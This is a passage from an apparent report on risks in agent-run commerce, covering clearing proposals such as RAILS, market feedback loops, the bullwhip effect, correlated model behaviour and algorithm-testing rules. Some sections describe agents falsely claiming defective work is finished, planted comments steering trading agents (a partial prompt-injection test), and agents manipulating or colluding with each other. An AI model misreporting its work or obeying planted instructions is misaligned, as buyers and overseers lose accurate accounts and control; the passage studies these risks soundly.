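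The third condition is the most important and the most open to dispute. If a 25-bar valve bursts in a 40-bar system and injures a worker, money can't undo the injury, though courts routinely award damages for injuries. A buffer such as liability insurance is no substitute for preventing the accident, but it can let the pump maker pay both the worker and its supplier, so the accident does not start a chain of missed payments.

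Setting the size of that buffer is hard because a single attack can make harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in reach at once. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee that uses invented inputs, only 3% of sessions involve an attack, but attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The true average loss is 2.1 times the figure obtained by multiplying the separate averages of those three factors, so an insurer that priced its policies from those averages would collect less than half of what it needed.

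A shared model makes the problem worse. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 manufacturers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $40,000 to an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, and $800,000, enough for 20 claims, will nearly always cover them. If all the agents share one model and fail together, the average loss is still $400,000 a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $40 million. A default fund paid for by the same manufacturers would run short that year too.

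### RAILS

Three proposals apply the language of clearing to agents, each in a different sense. The most detailed is RAILS, a protocol for deciding, before a payment becomes final, whether an agent did what its user asked. Both authors work at Evolutionairy AI, a Toronto company that is developing RAILS and stands to benefit if people accept their claim that agent commerce cannot grow without something like it.

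Their example closest to the valves is a laptop charger. A user lets an agent spend up to $60 at approved shops.

1. Before the purchase, the parties sign a structured record of the task. It states that the charger must deliver 100 watts and sets a minimum quality of evidence for releasing the money.
2. The agent buys a charger for $45 from an approved shop, but it picks the 65-watt version.
3. The protocol collects evidence and ranks it by how hard it would be to fake. The agent's own word ranks lowest. Above it come a statement the agent has signed, then witness statements and outside receipts, then records from tamper-resistant hardware, and finally mathematical proof.
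4. Several checkers vote. One confirms that the user authorised the payment, and another that the shop shipped the charger. A third finds 65 watts in an independent product record. A language model believes the agent's claim that the charger matches the request, but it has to declare that it relied on that claim. The claim falls below the minimum, so the model's vote counts for nothing.
5. The result is a failed purchase with the agent at fault. RAILS instructs the payment network to hold the money or start a reversal, and the decision becomes final after a period for appeals.

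The amount at stake, the difficulty of undoing the action and the agent's record determine how thorough these checks are and how much collateral the responsible party posts. There are four levels, from no collateral for small, clear tasks to full collateral for the most dangerous. This collateral is the closest equivalent to margin in RAILS, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that they have not proved that it is adequate.

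RAILS does not perform the other functions of a central counterparty. It does not become the buyer to every seller, net debts or keep a fund to absorb losses. It provides a way to decide who should pay, and leaves the payment itself to banks, payment networks and escrow services. If an agent's operator is bankrupt, RAILS can establish that the operator owes $40,000, but it cannot provide the money.

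The central guarantee of RAILS is that no significant payment rests on evidence below the agreed minimum. According to the paper, this follows directly from the protocol's rules and doesn't make the verdicts correct. The test used 180 invented cases in which an agent claimed to have finished a piece of work. Nine language models judged the claims, first on their own and then as checkers inside RAILS.

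When the only evidence was the agent's own report, the models working alone varied widely in how much defective work they approved. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved the most, at 96.7%, and Mistral Large approved 86.7%. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, approved none, but they also approved only 42% to 50% of the legitimate work. In 30 cases built as matched pairs, the honest and defective reports differed only in whether the work was actually defective, which the text did not reveal. No model approved the honest reports more often than the defective ones.

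RAILS approved no defective work with any of the nine models. That result is weak evidence of its ability to find defects, because its rules reject every case that rests on an agent's word alone. In a separate simulation, a strict minimum for all payments let nothing through when evidence was thin, while adjusting the minimum to the sum at stake let 40.7% of the transactions through. Perhaps the most useful finding is that all nine models caught every defect without RAILS when the evidence included a trustworthy log of failed tests. A buyer could demand such evidence without adopting the whole protocol.

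In the valve order, RAILS would catch the 25-bar valves only if an engineer had signed a record of the task that said 40 bar, because it compares the purchase with that record. Like a payment mandate, it cannot catch a wrong rating in the record itself. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan state this limit and assign the problem to the signing stage.

The other limit is timing. A shop can take back a charger, but the supplier has already made 1,000 valves to order by the time anyone compares them with the record. If the payment network then reverses the payment, an honest supplier takes the loss. So for made-to-order goods, somebody has to compare the order with the engineers' request before the foundry pours any metal.

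### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard, by Hua and colleagues, focuses on the handling of money, which RAILS leaves to others. It sets out when an escrow account releases a fee, when an agent's operator loses its collateral, and when an insurer pays. Two of its authors work at t54.ai, which publishes the software, and another works on an agent-commerce protocol at Virtuals, so this proposal also has commercial backers.

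The standard separates the agent's fee from any money the agent handles. In its running example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee goes into escrow. An underwriter, a firm that takes on risk for a price, offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20 and asks the agent's operator for $1 in collateral. If the user and the operator both accept, the $10 goes to the agent. An evaluator then examines the bank's receipt and decides whether to release the fee. If a covered failure has occurred, the underwriter repays the user. If either side refuses, the job can continue only if a person explicitly accepts the whole risk.

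For a simulation, Hua and colleagues set the premium as

premium = *p* × (*M* − collateral) × (1 + *l*),

where *M* is the money at risk, *p* is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, and *l* is a markup for costs and profit. For $40,000 with $4,000 in collateral, a true 1% chance of failure and a 25% markup, the premium is $450.

The underwriter doesn't know the true chance, though. In the simulation, its estimate combines the real failures it recognises with false alarms:

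*p* = true chance × (1 − missed failures) + (1 − true chance) × false alarms.

If it misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound jobs, its estimate is 5.75%, and the premium rises to about $2,588 for the same collateral. When failures are rare, false alarms determine most of the price. Many buyers would carry the risk themselves rather than pay that premium.

Unlike a central counterparty, the standard can cover performance failure, provided that the contract lists the failure and the evaluator recognises it. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan fairly criticise all such schemes for relying on somebody else to recognise the failure. In principle the two proposals fit together, with RAILS used to reach the verdict and the standard to transfer the money.

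But the standard covers each job separately, with no common fund and no netting across jobs, so a user's protection depends on the underwriter's ability to pay. An underwriter that insured thousands of agents on the same model could end up like AIG, with every policyholder claiming in the same week. The simulation ran 5,000 jobs with invented failure rates that were not meant to match real ones.

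### Clearing houses that read the messages

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, use "clearing house" in yet another sense. They want people to have agents that serve only them, not agents controlled by large platforms. Without platforms to police dealings between agents, they argue, independent clearing houses would have to do it. Agents would probably send their transactions through the clearing houses' secure servers. The clearing houses would stop agents from manipulating each other or planting instructions, look for collusion and fraud, and offer a remedy when something went wrong. They could also refuse agents without proper credentials.

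The clearing-house proposal takes up a single paragraph in an argument about platform power, with no design or test. Its advantage over the other two proposals is that an organisation handling every valve order could add up the twelve promises of 1,000 valves and warn that the supplier can make only 5,000. But it would have to read confidential negotiations, including each side's drawings and price limits. A break-in there could expose a whole industry's confidential information, and an outage could stop the industry from trading. Kapoor and colleagues think clearing houses would not become the new platforms because each would perform only one function, but merchants complain about the power of card networks, which also perform only one.

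| | Futures clearing house | RAILS | Agentic Risk Standard | Proposal by Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a failed counterparty | Yes | No | Yes, if an underwriter agrees | Promises a remedy but no fund |
| Nets debts | Yes | No | No | Not discussed |
| Decides whether the work was right | No | Yes | Leaves it to an evaluator | Polices conduct between agents |
| How far it has got | Decades of use | Specification, software and tests on invented cases | Specification, software and a simulation | An idea |

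De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say that RAILS's reliability score and clearing decisions are already in use, but that its rules on margin and collateral have yet to be tested at scale. They give no results from real transactions.

### Whether immediate payment makes clearing unnecessary

One reply is that clearing houses exist because traders wait to be paid, and agents don't have to wait. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes that agents pay each other through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it under fixed conditions. One agent deposits the payment, another does a computation and submits a cryptographic proof that the result is correct, and the program checks the proof and pays. Neither agent has to trust the other, and no debt remains for a third party to guarantee.

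This is largely convincing for small digital purchases. A buyer that pays a tenth of a cent for a database record can lose only that much, and insuring the purchase would cost more. A computation can also come with a proof that it was done correctly, but no such proof can show that a valve holds 40 bar. A test laboratory can sign a certificate and the program can check the signature, but the buyer still relies on the laboratory having tested the right valves at the right pressure.

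Immediate payment also gives up the benefit of netting. In the example with three firms, A needs $20 if the debts are netted, but if the firms pay in full, one after another, A needs $100 at the start and gets $80 back at the end. Trade credit lets firms avoid holding that much idle cash, and losing it would most hurt small suppliers that can't get loans.

The buyer also loses the chance to inspect the valves and withhold payment for any that leak. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe an energy agent that buys power from other agents during a surge in demand and pays for each block as it buys it. The power is used before anyone could dispute the purchase, so any check has to come before the payment.

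Xu also suggests that an agent without assets could pledge its reputation in place of collateral. But collateral compensates the injured party as well as discouraging cheating. If a supplier defaults, its loss of reputation does not give the manufacturer money to buy replacement valves.

Agents could adopt a compromise that engineering firms have long used for large orders, which is to pay in stages. The manufacturer might pay $12,000 with the order so that the supplier can start on the castings, $24,000 when the valves arrive, and the last $4,000 after they pass a pressure test. Neither side then has the full $40,000 at risk for the whole period. The test would also reveal a wrong rating, provided the person running it uses the pressure in the engineers' request rather than the one in the order.

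## Whether the lack of a public price weakens feedback

A half-finished valve order has no current price, so a clearing house could not calculate daily margin on it. But the missing price may also make agent commerce safer. The flash crash of 2010 was a case of reflexive feedback, a loop in which participants react to a signal and their reactions move the signal further. On an exchange the signal is the price, which every algorithm can read within a fraction of a second. When two firms bargain in private, other participants see no price to react to.

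### How a falling price feeds on itself

Suppose bad news takes 1% off the price of a share. Many funds run algorithms that must sell once losses pass a limit, and the fall pushes some funds past theirs. Their sales push the price down another 0.5%, more funds pass their limits, and the next round of sales takes off 0.25%. If each fall continues to be half the one before, the falls add up to 2%, twice what the news alone caused.

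Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings, gives the general formula

total fall = first fall / (1 − *g*),

where *g* is the loop gain, the further fall that each 1% fall sets off. If *g* is 0.5, the fall doubles. If it is 0.95, the fall becomes 20 times as large, and at 1 or above nothing in the formula stops it. The gain is a product of four numbers: the share of the market that agents manage, the share of that money under an automatic selling rule, how much the rule sells for each 1% fall, and how far each sale moves the price. If any of them is zero, the loop disappears.

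In the formula, a sale twice as large moves the price twice as far. On real exchanges, a sale has to be about four times as large to move the price twice as far, so cascades tend to weaken as they grow. When Kohli builds this into the simulation, selling does not become explosive at any tested level of agent use, up to 15% of the market.

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) explains why bargain hunters can disappear from a falling market just when buyers are most needed. Professional traders buy partly with borrowed money, and their lenders demand margin. Suppose a trader has $10 million of its own and the margin is 10%, so it can hold $100 million of shares. If the shares fall 5%, the trader has $5 million left and holds $95 million of shares. At 10% margin, $5 million supports only $50 million of shares, so the trader has to sell $45 million. If the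 lender also raises the margin to 20%, the trader can keep only $25 million of shares and has to sell $70 million.

These sales push the price down again, which causes new losses and may lead lenders to raise margins further. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a liquidity spiral. Lenders often can't tell whether a price fell because the company is worth less or because somebody sold in a hurry, so they protect themselves in both cases, which makes the spiral worse. The margin calls of March 2020 put traders under this kind of pressure.

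### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the US futures and securities regulators released on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds their own study of trading in the E-mini, where the crash began. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and each contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

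| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts an automated programme to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The programme sells about 35,000 of them, worth about $1.9 billion, while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Standing orders to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
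| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop |

The programme was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High trading volume usually means many buyers are present, but that afternoon much of it came from high-frequency traders buying contracts and quickly selling them to one another. As they traded more, the programme sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. So the crash involved a second feedback loop, which ran through public data on volume.

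High-frequency traders could not have absorbed the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Their holdings moved with prices as they had on the three days before, so this was not a sudden panic.

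Other traders bought E-minis while selling the matching shares, which carried the fall in prices from the futures market into the share market. Chilton (2010), a member of the futures commission at the time, wrote in *Crash Cart* that this spread the disruption "within minutes". He also saw no single culprit, because worrying economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. Researchers still disagree about how aggressively the programme sold.

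The crash fits only part of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, in which margin requirements limit how much traders can hold. The E-mini's fall was probably too short for lenders to raise their margins, so the high-frequency traders' own limits on their holdings constrained them instead.

### What a private price prevents

If the manufacturer's buying agent mistakenly agrees to pay $60 per valve instead of $40, the manufacturer loses $20,000 and the supplier gains it. No other manufacturer learns the price, so none changes its orders in response. In Kohli's formula, the last of the four numbers is zero for every firm outside the deal, so the loop gain is also zero. No lender revalues the manufacturer's valves every day and demands cash if they have lost value.

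This is a good argument, and it applies to most of what the manufacturer buys. Some price information still leaks. A supplier that got $60 from one customer may open with $60 when it talks to the next, and buying agents may quote one supplier's price to another. But this information spreads one conversation at a time, and each agent that hears it can ask for other quotes.

A larger gap in the argument is that private contracts can refer to public signals. AIG's swaps were private deals, yet a public downgrade of its credit rating entitled many banks to cash at the same time. Agents negotiating purchases could easily write similar terms. A supplier's agent might ask for the right to demand full prepayment if the manufacturer's credit rating drops, and hundreds of other suppliers' agents might do the same, especially if they work from the same template. One downgrade would then drain the manufacturer's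 cash within days. Contracts that tie the price of a valve to a published metal price also restore part of the feedback loop found on an exchange.

### Swings that travel through orders

Firms still see each other's orders when prices are hidden from them. In the bullwhip effect, small changes in customer purchases cause increasingly large swings in orders further up the supply chain.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how large the swings must be. Suppose each firm forecasts demand as the average of the last *p* periods and keeps enough stock, on hand or on order, to cover *L* periods, the time a delivery takes. If sales rise by 100 units this week, the firm has to replace those 100. Its average also rises by 100/*p*, so it wants another 100 × *L*/*p* in stock. When the busy week drops out of the average *p* weeks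 later, the firm orders that much less. The variance of its orders, compared with the variance of the demand it faces, is therefore at least

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

With a delivery time of two weeks and a five-week average, the result is 2.12. The next table applies this to the valve chain when customers buy 100 extra pumps in one week and every firm follows the same rule. Each pump contains one valve.

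| Who orders what | Extra units ordered at first | Variance of orders compared with pump sales |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer orders valves | 140 | At least 2.12 times |
| The supplier orders castings | 196 | At least 4.49 times |
| The foundry orders metal | 274 | At least 9.53 times |

Each firm in the table has only taken its customer's orders as evidence of future demand, without making a mistake or looking at a price. If all the firms could see the pump sales and based their forecasts on them, the bound for the foundry would drop from 9.53 to 6.28, but the foundry's orders would still swing widely because of the delays.

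The bound depends only on the ratio of *L* to *p*, so for faster agents, reordering often is less of a problem than reacting strongly to recent sales. An agent that reorders every working day, with a ten-day delivery time and sales averaged over 25 days, has the same bound of 2.12. If it averages over only five days to respond quickly to new trends, its bound is 13.

Orders can overstate demand during a shortage, because a buyer may order the same part from three suppliers, planning to keep whichever arrives first and cancel the rest. If twelve manufacturers each need 1,000 valves and all do this, suppliers receive orders for 36,000 and may expand to meet them. In 2001 the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory, partly because customers had placed duplicate orders during a shortage. Agents can send extra orders with almost no effort, so the practice could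 become more common unless suppliers charge for cancellation.

### Experiments with agents in a supply chain

In two 2026 experiments, language models played the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Deliveries take time, and each firm pays for unsold stock and for orders it can't fill. The players set only quantities, so price changes cannot cause any of the swings in orders.

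Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, told the agents the range of customer demand in advance and kept it steady, so there was nothing to forecast. With a fixed forecast, the formula of Chen and colleagues predicts no amplification. Yet the variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain with every team of agents, including those running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Jiang and colleagues found that the models, much like human players, order more when stock runs low and then order again because they do not fully count the goods already on the way. A simple ordering formula that subtracts goods in transit produced no significant bullwhip effect, which suggests that a firm should let ordinary code calculate the quantity and use the agent for the negotiation.

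When only the wholesaler, distributor or factory had a stronger model, that firm's costs fell, but the whole chain's costs were higher than when every firm used a weaker model. A stronger model at the retailer helped a little. The manufacturer in the valve example sells pumps to the final customers, so it could upgrade its agent with less risk to the other firms than the foundry could.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) used the harder version, in which only the retailer sees what customers buy. Without special preparation, GPT-5 mini ran the chain at 33% lower cost than teams of students had, and the small open model Qwen-3 4B at 77% lower cost. Older models did far worse than the students. But even with Qwen-3 4B, when the researchers repeated the game with identical customer demand, the retailer's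 orders hardly changed between runs while the factory's changed a great deal.

A fixed budget stopped agents that had run out of stock from placing enormous orders. It lowered total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which rarely placed such orders. Showing every agent the current customer demand reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model.

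The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether firms should share stock levels. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing made orders steadier in every team, while Long and colleagues report that it brought little benefit and often made orders swing more. The reason may be that the agents lacked different information in each experiment. Jiang and colleagues' agents already knew about demand but not the other firms' stock, which sharing revealed. Long and colleagues' agents lacked information about demand, and the stock figures may have distracted them from it.

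Both experiments use a single chain in which nobody can negotiate, explain an order or change supplier. In a real chain, a foundry's agent could ask why the supplier suddenly wants 196 more castings than usual, and the answer might stop the swing in orders. The bullwhip effect also takes weeks to build up, which gives people time to step in. However, the foundry's manager sees only larger orders from a regular customer, which look like good news.

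### Agents that reason alike

The bullwhip effect passes from one firm to the next. Agents can also make the same mistakes without any contact if they run on models that reason alike.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, start from a formula for the average action of *N* agents. Let *v* be the variance of a single agent's action, after removing the part that corrects a wrong price, and let *c* be the average correlation between two agents. Then

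variance of the average = (1 − *c*) × *v* / *N* + *c* × *v*.

The first term shrinks as more agents join, because their separate quirks cancel out. The second term does not depend on *N*, so adding agents cannot reduce the total below it.

To measure the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, its recent price movements, its volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap and compared what was left. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation between models of about 0.48. The average of eight models would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with less than 0.003 if the models were independent.

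The formula contains no price, so it also applies to orders for goods such as valves. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers' agents each misjudge how many valves to order, typically by 100 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 3,200 valves. If the errors have a correlation of 0.48, the total is typically off by about 69,000. These errors add up at the foundries that make the valve castings, whereas on an exchange they would add up in the price.

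The correlation was higher between more capable models. In the analysis by Ross and colleagues, the average capability of a pair explained 48% to 58% of the differences in correlation, depending on the measure of capability. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. A firm that chooses a different AI provider from its competitors may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

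Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pattern is less certain than the significance tests suggest. None of the models was stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Ross and colleagues also measured correlation, which doesn't necessarily reflect error. Two models that both buy after good news from analysts count as correlated, even if buying is sensible. Similarly, 1,000 agents buying valves could all correctly conclude that one foundry is the most reliable and together order more than it can make.

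Agents can also make correlated decisions without copying each other. Nagaraj and Lee report that Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a herding experiment first run on finance professionals. Each participant received a private clue and could see what earlier participants had chosen. The models followed their own clue in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Chains of imitation affected up to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. This is reassuring for markets where agents watch each other. But buying agents that bargain in private cannot see each other's choices to copy them, and a low tendency to imitate does not prevent them from reaching the same wrong conclusion separately.

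### Similar opinions and identical rules

Kohli's October 2026 model of agent-run wealth management combines the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured with figures on how concentrated the use of AI models is. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in each agent's view comes from its own client's circumstances. Under that assumption, millions of agents have views as varied as those of about 2.0 independent investors, based on the market shares of consumer chatbots, where one provider had 80.5% of use in September 2026. The number rises to 2.7 with the shares implied by companies' spending on AI models, and would reach only 3.5 if no provider had more than a tiny share. Company purchasing agents are probably closer to 2.7 than to 2.0, though nobody has measured this.

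In the simulation, automatic safety rules caused the large falls. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when volatility passed a target, and 30% halved them after a 15% loss. These agents all used the same risk model and sold immediately, so they tended to sell together. Similar views did not cause market-wide selling, because investors acting on opinions mostly move money from one share to another. They crowd into the same few shares but leave the total invested roughly unchanged.

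| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst five-day falls that agents caused |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of a dominant one | None (+0.2%) |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% |
| Different thresholds in different agents' rules | −52% |
| Spread sales, different thresholds and a cap on agents' trading in stress | −63% |

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the simulated market fell by 39.7% without the agents and by another 8.6 percentage points with them. In 2008 the agents did not deepen the final low, because they sold early in a long decline and had begun to buy again before it ended, which they would not have time to do in a rapid fall.

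One independent researcher produced the simulation, which covers 20 large US shares. Its agents follow fixed rules and do not run on language models, so it cannot show whether real agents would follow the rules, override them or invent others. It represents other investors only through a formula for how prices respond, which leaves out bargain hunters who might stop a fall and traders who might sell ahead of the agents.

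The distinction between opinions and rules is still useful for valves. Similar opinions would push many buyers towards the same foundry, as they pushed investors into the same shares, while identical rules could make everybody order at once. Suppose a software company ships its purchasing agent with the default rule "when stock falls below two weeks' use, order four weeks' use". If a port closes for ten days, thousands of factories cross that line in the same week and all place double-sized orders. Their suppliers get a surge of orders, then none for several weeks. The software company could make the most effective of the three single changes by Kohli in the table at almost no cost, by giving each customer a slightly different threshold.

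The central-bank simulations that Breeden mentioned could help separate the two causes. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and its partners will place asset managers that use language models in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. A poster for the project lists among its aims finding what drives correlated behaviour, testing whether it amplifies stress, and exploring ways to change it. The project began in June, and BIS has not yet published results. It covers the choice of investments in a traded market, so even a clear answer would apply only partly to firms that buy goods in private.

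### False information that reaches everyone

Shared information is an obvious source of common shocks. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one share. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through, and dropped to $90 after two thirds. The traders were agents running on the same language model and simple programs that traded at random. Every agent saw the price and a slightly imprecise estimate of the true value.

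With no misleading commentary, the price tracked the true value more closely as language-model agents replaced random traders. Agreement between agents is useful when they are right. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only language-model agents in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. With neutral comments, every trade moved the price towards the true value. With false comments, only 42% of the trades by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and 68% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

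The result probably overstates the danger of ordinary false news. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured prompt injection. All eight comments agreed in every round, and no source contradicted them. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times.

The simulation has a public price, so only part of it applies to private deals. The agents' shared belief does not depend on a price, and the same comments could mislead a thousand buying agents that never trade on an exchange. Suppose a trade website wrongly reports that one foundry's castings crack under pressure. Agents at hundreds of pump makers and valve suppliers read the report overnight and move their orders elsewhere by morning. The foundry loses most of its business in a day, and other foundries receive more orders than they can fill. This could happen even if the ratio *r*, the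 number of firms each faulty firm infects, were zero throughout.

Deals between companies do not move a public price as trades on an exchange do, so an error affects fewer bystanders but is harder to correct. On the exchange, wrong trades distort the price for everyone, including traders who never read the comments. A valve buyer that missed the false report can still buy from the foundry, perhaps at a discount. But when a share trades far below its value, a well-informed investor has a reason to buy it, and buying corrects the price. In the valve market, the foundry has to call its customers one by one and persuade them that the report is false.

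Using different models protects against shocks that affect one provider, such as a faulty model update, but not against false information that reaches every provider's agents, such as an article they can all read. In Kohli's simulation, corrupting the views of a provider that served 80% of agents caused a fall of 1.05%, while corrupting one of ten equal providers caused a fall of 0.19%. When the same false information reached the agents of every provider, the fall was about 1.2% however many providers there were.

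### The alarm and the pause

A public price can feed a spiral, but it also lets people see it happening. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, anyone with a data feed could see the E-mini collapsing. The exchange's software was designed to pause trading when a chain of automatic orders was about to push the price more than six index points outside its expected path. It paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

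The price turned within moments of the pause, which is strong evidence that the pause helped, though a single event can't prove it. The pause was possible because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could watch one price and stop every trade. Individual shares traded on many venues without a similar shared safeguard. The most absurd prices appeared in those shares, and the exchanges later had to cancel those trades. US regulators afterwards introduced halts for individual shares that apply on every venue. In this respect agent commerce is closer to the share market of 2010 than to the E-mini, and it has no common venue where regulators could add a halt.

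Suppose a faulty update makes a thousand buying agents order ten times as many valves as they need. No public price jumps, and each supplier sees only one or two surprisingly large orders, which it welcomes. Several weeks may pass before a foundry runs out of capacity and somebody asks why. Slow delivery gives people time to act, but only if they know there is a problem, and by the time they find out, much of the metal may already have been poured.

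An alarm could use quantities instead of prices. Kohli proposes that each wealth-management platform add up its clients' trades and send only the total, with a little random noise to protect their privacy, so that a supervisor can see how much all the agents together are buying or selling. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the estimate of how independently the agents behave was typically off by only 0.2%. But false alarms triggered a trading cap based on these noisy totals on an extra 23% of days. With ten million clients, the cap worked as well as one based on exact figures.

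Companies that sell purchasing agents could publish similar totals for valves, castings or steel. A manufacturer would learn that orders across the industry had tripled in a week, but not who placed them. The categories would have to be broad, because a total for a specialised valve with three buyers would reveal too much even with noise added. The totals would also help with the bullwhip effect, since the foundry could compare its customers' orders with sales further down the chain.

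Acting on the alarm is harder. Breeden asks whether authorities can both observe and contain what AI agents do in markets. An exchange can contain it by pausing trading in a share for a few seconds or minutes, and investors can still make the same trades afterwards. But a week without orders for valves could stop a pump factory, and a halt on medical supplies could harm patients. It would be safer to stop only unusual orders, such as those more than three times a buyer's normal quantity.

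Suppliers can act without waiting for an industry-wide system. The valve supplier's software can add up November orders, stop accepting new ones when the total reaches the supplier's capacity of 5,000, and alert a person to call the customers whose orders have suddenly grown.

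## Testing trading algorithms and testing agents

The valve supplier can test its capacity limit by sending the software made-up orders and checking that it stops at 5,000. The agent that negotiates those orders is much harder to test, because the same request can lead to a different conversation each time. Financial regulators wrote their testing rules for software like the capacity limit, which gives the same result whenever it receives the same input.

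### What EU rules require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires investment firms in the European Union to test their trading algorithms.

| When | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Run conformance tests, which check that the algorithm works with the exchange's order-matching system and reads its data correctly |
| Before launch | Test for unintended behaviour and for performance in stressed markets, on systems separate from the live ones |
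| At launch | Get approval from a person whom senior management has designated, and set limits on the algorithm's orders, positions, securities and venues |
| During trading | Block orders with extreme prices or sizes, generate alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel every unfilled order at once |
| Every year | Review all algorithms and controls, and run stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |
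| With every material change | Repeat the conformance tests, and record who made the change, who approved it and when |

The European Commission lets firms use a test environment supplied by an exchange or a software vendor, but each firm remains responsible for its own testing and for any software it buys.

In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they change its decision rules, use it in a new market, replace an outside data provider or retrain a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

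RTS 6 applies to investment firms, so it does not require a manufacturer to test its buying agent. The manufacturer could adopt the same routine voluntarily, but conformance testing would not work as well. An exchange's members can all test against its one system, whereas the buying agent may deal with hundreds of suppliers' agents, and each supplier can change its agent without telling anyone.

### Replaying a trading day

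Suppose the pension fund's algorithm buys 5,000 shares at 10:14 when it should have bought 500. The fund has stored that morning's market data, so its engineers can rerun the algorithm on it. The same code, data and starting conditions give the same orders, so the mistake reappears. The engineers correct the code and replay the last 250 trading days. They compare the old and new orders to confirm that only the faulty ones have changed.

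Replay has a weakness even for testing trading algorithms, because recorded prices do not react to new orders. An algorithm could sell 75,000 futures contracts in a replay without moving the price. A language model may also have seen the recorded period in its training data. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that models can recall old financial facts in a way that looks like forecasting, so a replay can make a trading agent look better than it is.

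A replay of a recorded negotiation can stop making sense after one message. The supplier's agent wrote "We can do $40 if you confirm today" in reply to a specific question. If the buying agent asks about castings instead, the recorded reply no longer fits. The manufacturer can replace the recording with a simulated supplier, but then it is testing its agent against its own guess about how suppliers behave.

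### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its software failed on 1 August 2012, although nothing in the software was random. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the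 installation.

On 1 August, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which had lost its counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

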